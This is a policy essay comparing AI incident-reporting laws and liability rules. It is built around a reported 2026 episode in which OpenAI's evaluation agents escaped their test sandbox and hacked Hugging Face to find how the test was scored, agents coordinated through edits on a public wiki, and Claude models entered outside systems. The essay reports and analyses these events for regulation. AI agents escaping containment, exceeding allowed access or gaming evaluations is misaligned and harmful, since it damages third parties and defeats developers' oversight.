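California's SB 53 grew out of disappointment with voluntary reporting. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety policies, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 five days before the July attack began.

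| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety policies and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
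| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Outside checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation of some models under the Code |
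| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety policy, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

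The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but California and New York set no fine for failing to do so. In the European Union, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million.

Illinois is the only state to require audits, and its law avoids some of the Accord's weaknesses. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own policy, so a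 company with a weak policy could pass.

The EU deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

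### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw and got out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found no effect on customers' other models and datasets, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

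Hardwareluxx reports that the agents were looking for the solution to their test. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. It counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it and made it public on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

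Anthropic then searched the records of more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems. A mistake in setting up the tests had given the models internet access. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July, although the earliest dated from April.

Four outside security researchers uncovered a third set of events. They found that from 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to leave results and hints for one another. Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when.

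Some governments found out later than others. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the July break-ins before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia learned after a delay about an incident involving the portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

The state laws would not reliably have prevented that delay. They require a developer to notify the state, but not the organisation its model has attacked. California's officials may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

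### Why California's law did not cover the first break-ins

SB 53 requires a developer to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
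4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

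The attack on Hugging Face resembled the conduct in this definition, since the agents escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack. But they injured nobody, and no damage near $1 billion has been reported, so the attack does not fit any of the first three categories.

The fourth category comes closer to applying because it requires no injury or damage. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke through a technical barrier without deceiving anyone, or that one intrusion did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations would probably help it less, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. California's reading is reasonable, but another official could have read the same words differently.

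Legislators had deliberately narrowed the law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Parts of a broader version remain in SB 53's whistleblower protections, where the definition includes thefts of model weights that damage property. Under the narrower version, if a thief copied a developer's most capable model, the developer would probably not have to report it to the state until somebody was hurt.

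Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. The attack on Hugging Face fits those criteria better, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether it increased the risk. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

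New York and Illinois adopted California's four categories almost word for word. Their 72-hour deadlines are much stricter than California's 15 days, but they apply only to incidents that fit one of the categories. If both laws had been in force in July, they probably would not have required a report of the attack either. New York may be able to fix this without a new statute, because its new office can write rules that add reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

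The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act may have a similar gap, because it excludes structured testing and models that a developer does not offer to others. OpenAI's agents broke out during a structured test, and one of the models was an internal prototype that the company did not plan to release. The exclusions make sense for tests that stay inside the laboratory, but they are harder to defend once an agent gets out, because the breach at Hugging Face was the same whether or not OpenAI was selling the model.

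SB 53 gives California some other ways to learn about such events. A large developer's safety policy must cover the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, and the state can sue if the developer breaks its own policy. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The summer's events support that criticism. Hugging Face detected one case, outside researchers found another, and Anthropic discovered the rest only when it went back through its records.

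### How the European Union responded

The EU's enforcement powers over general AI models took effect on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's announcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can fine a company for a misleading answer and can evaluate the model if the answers are not enough.

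The Commission did not name the companies that received the requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, later confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hardwareluxx, the two companies had volunteered information, but the Commission found it insufficient.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. Some lawyers think the July break-ins fall outside the Act. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That seems a sensible reading of the exemption's purpose, but Punto Informatico says companies may challenge it in court.

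The EU still got further than California because its regulator could demand information before anyone had settled whether the companies had broken the law. In California, a developer must report an incident only if it meets the law's definition, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

### Attempts to close the gap

On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted developers to do more to stop models from getting around internal security.

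Journalists presented OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 as a reversal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI had opposed the law, and Engadget dates the opposition to 2024. But Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until January 2025, so the earlier date must refer to SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, which complained about a patchwork of state rules, did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had become more favourable to state regulation, but there is little evidence that it had opposed SB 53.

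OpenAI's proposal is useful because it would make developers look for incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that monitors its tests poorly has less to report. Anthropic did not know about its earliest case for about three months. But a duty to monitor should come with a duty to report what the monitoring finds, and OpenAI's statement is clearer about monitoring than about reporting. Its wording might also not cover the events on DseWiki, a public website with little confidential information to compromise.

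California's new process for validating AI auditors will not by itself lead to audits, because SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor. SB 1047 included that requirement. In February Wiener predicted that the requirement could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

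In November the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long review of SB 53. The review calls the law a critical first step that produces evidence for later policies. It says California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several people who worked on the review have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports. The better incident reporting it calls for would create more work for all three.

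#### Congress and the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. It is considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and part of the dispute over the bill is about what would happen to state laws. Anthropic has drafted its own bill.

As a compromise, each state's law already lets officials accept a federal reporting requirement in place of the state's own, provided the federal one is at least as strict. New York would still want copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal system only if it also required independent audits. A developer could then follow one set of rules in all three states. But this works only if Congress leaves the state laws in place, because overriding them would take away the states' power to insist on anything stricter.

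Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. But if Congress copied its definition of a critical safety incident, the national law would have the same gap that California found in July. Congress could close that gap by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if no one can yet estimate the cost of the damage. That rule would cover the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three cases.

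The Democrats who take control of both houses in January 2027 may be more willing to keep the state laws. To enact a bill, they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that sought a single national policy and discouraged state regulation of AI, so a bill that lets states go further may struggle to become law.

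### Objections to wider reporting

A broader definition could give officials too many trivial reports to review. Frontier developers run enormous numbers of tests, and models often behave strangely in them. If every strange result had to be reported, a small state office could spend its time on harmless errors and miss the dangerous ones. France's register of nanomaterials filled up with unusable data when nobody checked the entries.

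But Anthropic's search suggests that a well-chosen definition need not produce many reports. It found three break-ins in more than 140,000 runs, few enough that officials could read every report carefully. Officials would also need a sensible way to count incidents. The edits on DseWiki are more useful as one report about 3,103 agents than as 14,666 separate incidents.

Developers also worry that a full account of how an agent escaped might help a rival or show a criminal how to attack them. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and developers may redact the documents they publish. SB 53 also requires officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before they share a report.

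This secrecy is a problem because other developers may need the same information. If one company learns that its test environments leak, its competitors should check theirs that week. The state laws provide only for yearly reports with anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A state could reduce the delay by sending every developer a short warning that describes the weakness without naming the company.

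Another objection is that the rules will soon be out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after SB 53 passed that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the computing threshold, although government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models could fall below it. California's technology department must therefore recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It can't change them itself, so the law will keep up only if the legislature acts on its advice. The definition of an incident was out of date sooner than the threshold, and the yearly review doesn't cover it.

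The most serious objection is that companies will stay silent if a report can be used to punish them. An incident may show that a developer broke its own safety policy, which can cost it $1 million under SB 53. In Illinois, the developer must send its report directly to the attorney general, the official who can sue it. None of the three states promises leniency to a developer that reports promptly.

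The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. Fear of punishment did not stop Anthropic from announcing three break-ins previously unknown to the public, but it did so just after its main rival had admitted something worse, when doing so was probably less embarrassing than usual.

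### How aviation encouraged people to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's. Nuclear operators had a similar problem in 1979, when a warning about a stuck valve never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

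The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts read each report, call the person who sent it if they need more detail, and remove anything that would identify that person. They warn the aviation authorities about urgent hazards and publish many of the anonymised reports.

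People who report also get limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, although it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years.

NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people in aviation trust the system but doesn't measure how much safer it has made flying. Accidents became much rarer over the same decades, but better aircraft, training and warning equipment could explain most of the improvement. NASA cautions that the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them.

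Denmark provides better evidence on whether protection makes people report. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year, partly because they feared punishment and publicity. In 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported, except in cases such as accidents and gross negligence. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, and were surely reporting a larger share of their mistakes. The law introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but it shows that a government can require reports without punishing everyone who sends one.

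A state could treat AI developers similarly. They could report incidents to a body that has no power to fine them, and the state could waive the fine for an unintended breach if the developer reported it within a few days. A developer that hid an incident would still face a large fine. The immunity should cover only the state's penalties, so that an organisation like Hugging Face could still claim compensation.

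Confidentiality would be harder than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and anyone in the industry would know which one had filed a report about hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test. Companies may also have lawyers write their reports. Individual engineers could be franker, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

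Aviation handles its worst events outside its confidential system. An American airline must notify federal investigators immediately after an accident, and the investigators publish their findings. Under that model, the developer would have to report the attack on Hugging Face, and the public could eventually read the report, because the attack had a victim. A confidential channel would better suit an event like the one that led OpenAI to stop a training run in September, since other developers could check for the same weakness before one of their own agents found it.

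## Frontier AI: who pays when a model does harm

Under a stronger reporting law, California would have learned about the break-in at Hugging Face, but the law would not have covered the cost of the clean-up. Liability law determines whether the victim or the developer bears that cost. A developer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them.

Congress has not passed a law on when AI developers must pay for the harm their models do. Courts therefore rely mostly on each state's rules on negligence and defective products.

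### What a company will spend to prevent a disaster

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The developer could spend $200 million on a safeguard that halves that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million in expected harm, so the public would want the developer to buy it.

Under strict liability, a company that could pay the whole $100 billion would also want to buy the safeguard, because it would cut the company's expected bill by $500 million. But a company that can pay at most $20 billion loses only that much in a disaster, however much worse the harm is. The safeguard saves it half a percent of $20 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the $200 million price, so it takes the risk. The safeguard is worth its price only to a company that can pay at least $40 billion in damages.

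Norvik, the battery company, had the same problem with $18 million. Some AI developers are worth far more than $40 billion, but much of that value depends on sales that investors expect. A disaster could wipe out those sales just as the claims arrived.

#### Insurance

Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $30 billion of insurance on top of its own $20 billion. If the insurer inspects the model and bases the premium on what it finds, the safeguard saves the company half a percent of $50 billion, or $250 million, and the company buys it. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, the safeguard still saves only $100 million. Victims would then receive more money after a disaster, but the insurance would not make a disaster less likely.

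The company has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because its premiums would fund compensation it could never have paid itself. Trout therefore proposes making insurance compulsory for catastrophic risks. Ideally, the few largest developers would jointly own a specialised insurer, as nuclear operators own NEIL. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, because the risk would stay with the developer. Trout works for AIUC, the company that certifies AI agents. AIUC could benefit from such a law, although it did not fund his article. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance.

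The sums would be hard to raise. The owners of 95 American reactors and their insurers together provide $16.3 billion, and there are far fewer frontier developers to share a loss. Ordinary insurers have also become more cautious. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to business policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI.

#### Damages for near misses

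Nobody could collect damages after an AI disaster that destroyed the legal system. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for such risks earlier, when a model does a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his hypothetical example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer side effects and sue. The manipulation suggests that a more capable system might wait for a bigger opportunity to escape human control. Weil would therefore have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

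Suppose that in our example near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster, and that the safeguard halves the chance of both. The company can't pay $800 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. A penalty of $8 billion for each near miss would add that amount in expected penalties, and the company could afford it. The safeguard would then save the company $400 million in expected penalties plus the original $100 million, for a total equal to the safeguard's full value to the public.

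This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters, as Weil acknowledges. If they were equally likely, the penalty would have to be $80 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. The court would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss did $100 million in harm, an $8 billion award would be eighty times the compensation, so Congress might have to create a civil penalty instead.

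#### Regulation

An agency could order the company to install the safeguard. That works even if the company owns little, and nobody has to wait for an accident. But the agency has to know that the safeguard exists, while liability can work even if only the company knows about it. Weil prefers liability for this reason. He doubts that regulators can yet write rules that would make frontier models safe. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as for new drugs.

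| Arrangement | What the $200 million safeguard saves the company | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and it can pay $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, and it can pay $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| The same, plus $30 billion of insurance priced by risk | $250 million | Yes |
| The same, plus $30 billion of insurance at a flat price | $100 million | No |
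| The same, plus an $8 billion penalty for each near miss | $500 million | Yes |
| A regulator orders the safeguard | The penalty for disobeying | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |

### Negligence when there is no custom

A negligence rule could give the company a stronger incentive, as it did for Norvik, because a careful company owes nothing. Buying the safeguard would then remove the whole 1 percent chance of losing $20 billion, which is worth $200 million, exactly what the safeguard costs. But this assumes a court would certainly have required the safeguard. If the company thinks there is only an even chance of that, the expected saving falls to $100 million and it again declines to buy.

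Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what others in its trade do. In a young industry, companies may agree little on what precautions to take, or may all be equally careless. A famous shipping case shows how a court can deal with carelessness across a whole industry.

In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges up the east coast of the United States when they met a gale. Two barges sank off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owner pointed out that tug companies did not generally supply receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and courts must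 decide for themselves what is required.

The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. After Anthropic's break-ins, for example, a jury could decide that a reasonable developer checks that a hacking test is cut off from the internet, even if no other developer does.

But Hand's case involved a cheap radio that anyone could buy, and nobody sells a comparable device for keeping a model within its limits. Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts would expect a developer to know the common techniques but not to adopt recent research that hadn't been proven in practice. Negligence law can therefore punish an industry for ignoring a known precaution, but it gives companies less reason to look for a new one.

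### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil argues that negligence is also too narrow a test. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip at all. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably win in court, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail. Weil would treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which people must pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. The developer would then have to consider whether to release the model at all.

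Choi, who is also a legal scholar, prefers negligence. Strict liability encourages companies to use what they know about preventing harm, but he argues that if they don't know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost, the damages only punish them. Under negligence, the people who build a model also have to explain what they did. He suggests that courts could judge developers as they judge doctors, by the accepted practices of their profession. Experts would have to testify about those practices, and courts could still condemn the obviously bad ones.

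Choi's first argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer that can't make a model safe can still delay it, limit who uses it or pay for research. His proposal would also let a young industry set the standard by which courts judge it, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do. But Choi is right that a negligence trial produces a public account of what careful developers do, which a strict liability trial may not. Other companies could learn from that account.

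Neither rule covers every loss. Courts often refuse to compensate people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. If an agent shut down a payment network for a day, shops that lost sales might recover nothing, however careless the developer had been.

### Aircraft: strict at first, relaxed later

A legislature or court can change its liability rule over time. American law on damage from falling aircraft began strict and became more lenient as flying matured.

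In 1822 a New York court made a balloonist pay for vegetables that he and a crowd of onlookers crushed when he landed in a garden. A century later, many states adopted a model law that made aircraft owners liable for damage on the ground even if they had not been negligent. In 1938 the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers that summarises the law, classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because even careful pilots could not yet make it safe.

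From the 1950s, more courts required proof of negligence. The Washington Supreme Court did so in 1987, in a case about a plane that came down on a garage in Seattle. By then most courts considered flying an ordinary activity that people could do safely with reasonable care. A few states kept the strict rule, and the Institute still supported it in 1977.

The change was possible because strict liability for dangerous activities depends partly on how common the activity is and whether reasonable care can make it safe. Courts can relax the rule as those facts change. Congress, by contrast, had to guess how many years the spaceflight industry would need. The strict rule also protected people on the ground, who had not chosen to take part in an experiment and could not protect themselves.

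Aviation grew enormously while the strict rule was widespread, so the rule evidently didn't cripple it. It is harder to say whether the rule made flying safer, because the federal government had also been licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft since the 1920s. Airlines did not get the more lenient rule by passing any particular test of their judgment.

Strict liability for young technologies might not transfer easily to AI. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, so a court might decide that AI is too common for strict liability, even though developers still can't reliably control it. A legislature could avoid this problem by applying strict liability to the few companies that train frontier models and relaxing it only when independent tests showed that reasonable care was enough.

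### The proposals

Lawmakers have proposed several different standards:

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | It fails to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act | Its system has a defective design, lacks warnings, breaks an express promise or is unreasonably dangerous | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
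| Senate duty-of-care draft | It fails to design advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It fails to use reasonable safeguards against hacking that it should have foreseen | Announced by two senators in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Its system does harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
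| EU AI Liability Directive | It is at fault, with easier proof for victims | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Its product is defective, even if it was careful | Applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 |

SB 1047 would have made reasonable care an explicit duty for developers of the largest models, but only California's attorney general could have sued over a breach. Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on how people used them. SB 53, which became law a year later, does not include an explicit duty of reasonable care.

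#### Hacking by agents

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to the summer's break-ins. Congress wrote the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for human intruders. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) question whether that law applies to a company whose agent broke in without instructions. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could be an obstacle, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability.

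The bill instead uses two standards of fault. As MeriTalk describes them, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The developer standard is closer to negligence and should be easier to prove.

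Under this standard, OpenAI would find it hard to deny that it had reason to know its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they could do it. The dispute would be about whether it had isolated and monitored them well enough.

Developers could also face criminal charges, and Murphy said the heads of AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison. The threat of prison can deter an executive even when the company couldn't pay damages. But prison is a severe penalty for failing to meet a standard that the industry hasn't yet worked out.

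#### The House and Senate drafts

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, the bill's test compares the AI system with a human being. Under this test, OpenAI would have to pay for what its agents did at Hugging Face, because a person who broke in would have acted unlawfully. The rule resembles the one that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs.

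One difficulty is that many acts are unlawful only if the person had a certain intention. The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts can deal with this because they already attribute intentions to companies. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* lists the factors courts would consider, such as how far the system departed from its instructions and whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles. Courts would not hold the AI system itself responsible, so they need only Pettit's argument that a company can be responsible and don't have to decide whether a model can be.

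The Senate duty-of-care draft comes from negotiations among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The government could also stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a release could prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for. But the draft would override state AI laws, while Trahan's would leave state law in place. Victims could be worse off if a federal law removed their state-law claims without letting them sue over the new duty.

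The AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would apply product liability to AI systems in general. Individuals and federal and state attorneys general could sue, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Businesses that use an AI system could be liable if they misuse or substantially modify it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that such a business could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. That would give business customers a reason to avoid developers that couldn't pay damages.

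Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 must start again. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of new laws uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

#### Europe

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

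The EU's new Product Liability Directive survived, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system therefore doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If the technology makes a defect or its effects too hard to prove, a court can presume them. But only individuals can claim, which would exclude a company such as Hugging Face. Developers can also generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. In a young industry, this defence could excuse many of the most serious faults.

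### The first lawsuits

Some families have sued AI companies without waiting for legislatures to act. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to continue, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

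In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April, sued OpenAI. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI rushed the model to market. They rely on both strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says he misused the product.

Section 230 may not protect developers in such cases because, as Choi points out, a chatbot's answers come from the company's own system, not from other users.

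These lawsuits are about people who talked to a chatbot for months and left a record of what it told them, but a stranger harmed by an agent may not know which company's model was involved. Developers are also trying to pass the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't normally stop an injured outsider from suing the developer, but it may let the developer recover what it pays from a customer who knew much less about the model.

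### Objections

#### Liability would slow innovation

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that two of Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. At the hearing where Ohm testified, Republican senators worried about falling behind China. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer can still release it and charge customers enough to cover the damages. If the expected damages exceed the benefits, society should want the developer to wait.

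Weil's reply assumes that developers can charge for most of the good they do. Suppose a model would bring the public $5 billion in benefits and cause $1 billion in expected harm, but the developer would earn only $400 million from it, because many people use it free. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for the harm would keep the model off the market, and the public would lose a net $4 billion. This is a stronger reason to subsidise some uses or share some of the cost than to make injured bystanders pay for everyone else's benefits.

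The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) objects in particular to lawsuits by private, for-profit lawyers. It thinks state officials already have the tools to protect people from unlawful uses of AI. Officials can ignore the weak claims that a private lawyer might bring in the hope of a settlement, along with strong claims that deserve to be heard.

#### Nobody may be able to trace the harm

Weil accepts that liability works badly when the chain of causes is long. If AI systems spread false stories before an election, no particular voter could show how much she had lost. If a developer published details that helped its rivals catch up, and one of them rushed out a dangerous model as a result, that rival's victims could not sue the first developer. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers on a Washington panel also mentioned open models that several parties have modified.

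Developers have a weaker excuse when their own agents act unexpectedly. Choi thinks a court would probably hold a developer responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what it would do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, asked senators to make developers preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. Investigators could then trace what an agent did, and developers would find it harder to benefit from poor records.

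#### Companies will say less

Hawley's hearing also brought out a conflict between liability and openness. Chris Painter, president of METR, asked companies to tell the public more about unwanted behaviour by their agents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). But a detailed account of what went wrong can help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. If Hawley and Murphy's bill had been law in July, OpenAI's lawyers might well have objected to publishing a long technical report.

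Aviation law offers a partial solution. People suing for damages over a plane crash in the United States cannot use the federal investigators' report as evidence, but they can use the facts the investigators gathered. This lets investigators draw conclusions about causes without deciding who pays. Congress could make the same rule for reports on AI incidents. Companies would still face some risk, since a plaintiff's lawyer could read the report and learn what evidence to ask for.

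### Can damages teach a company to govern itself?

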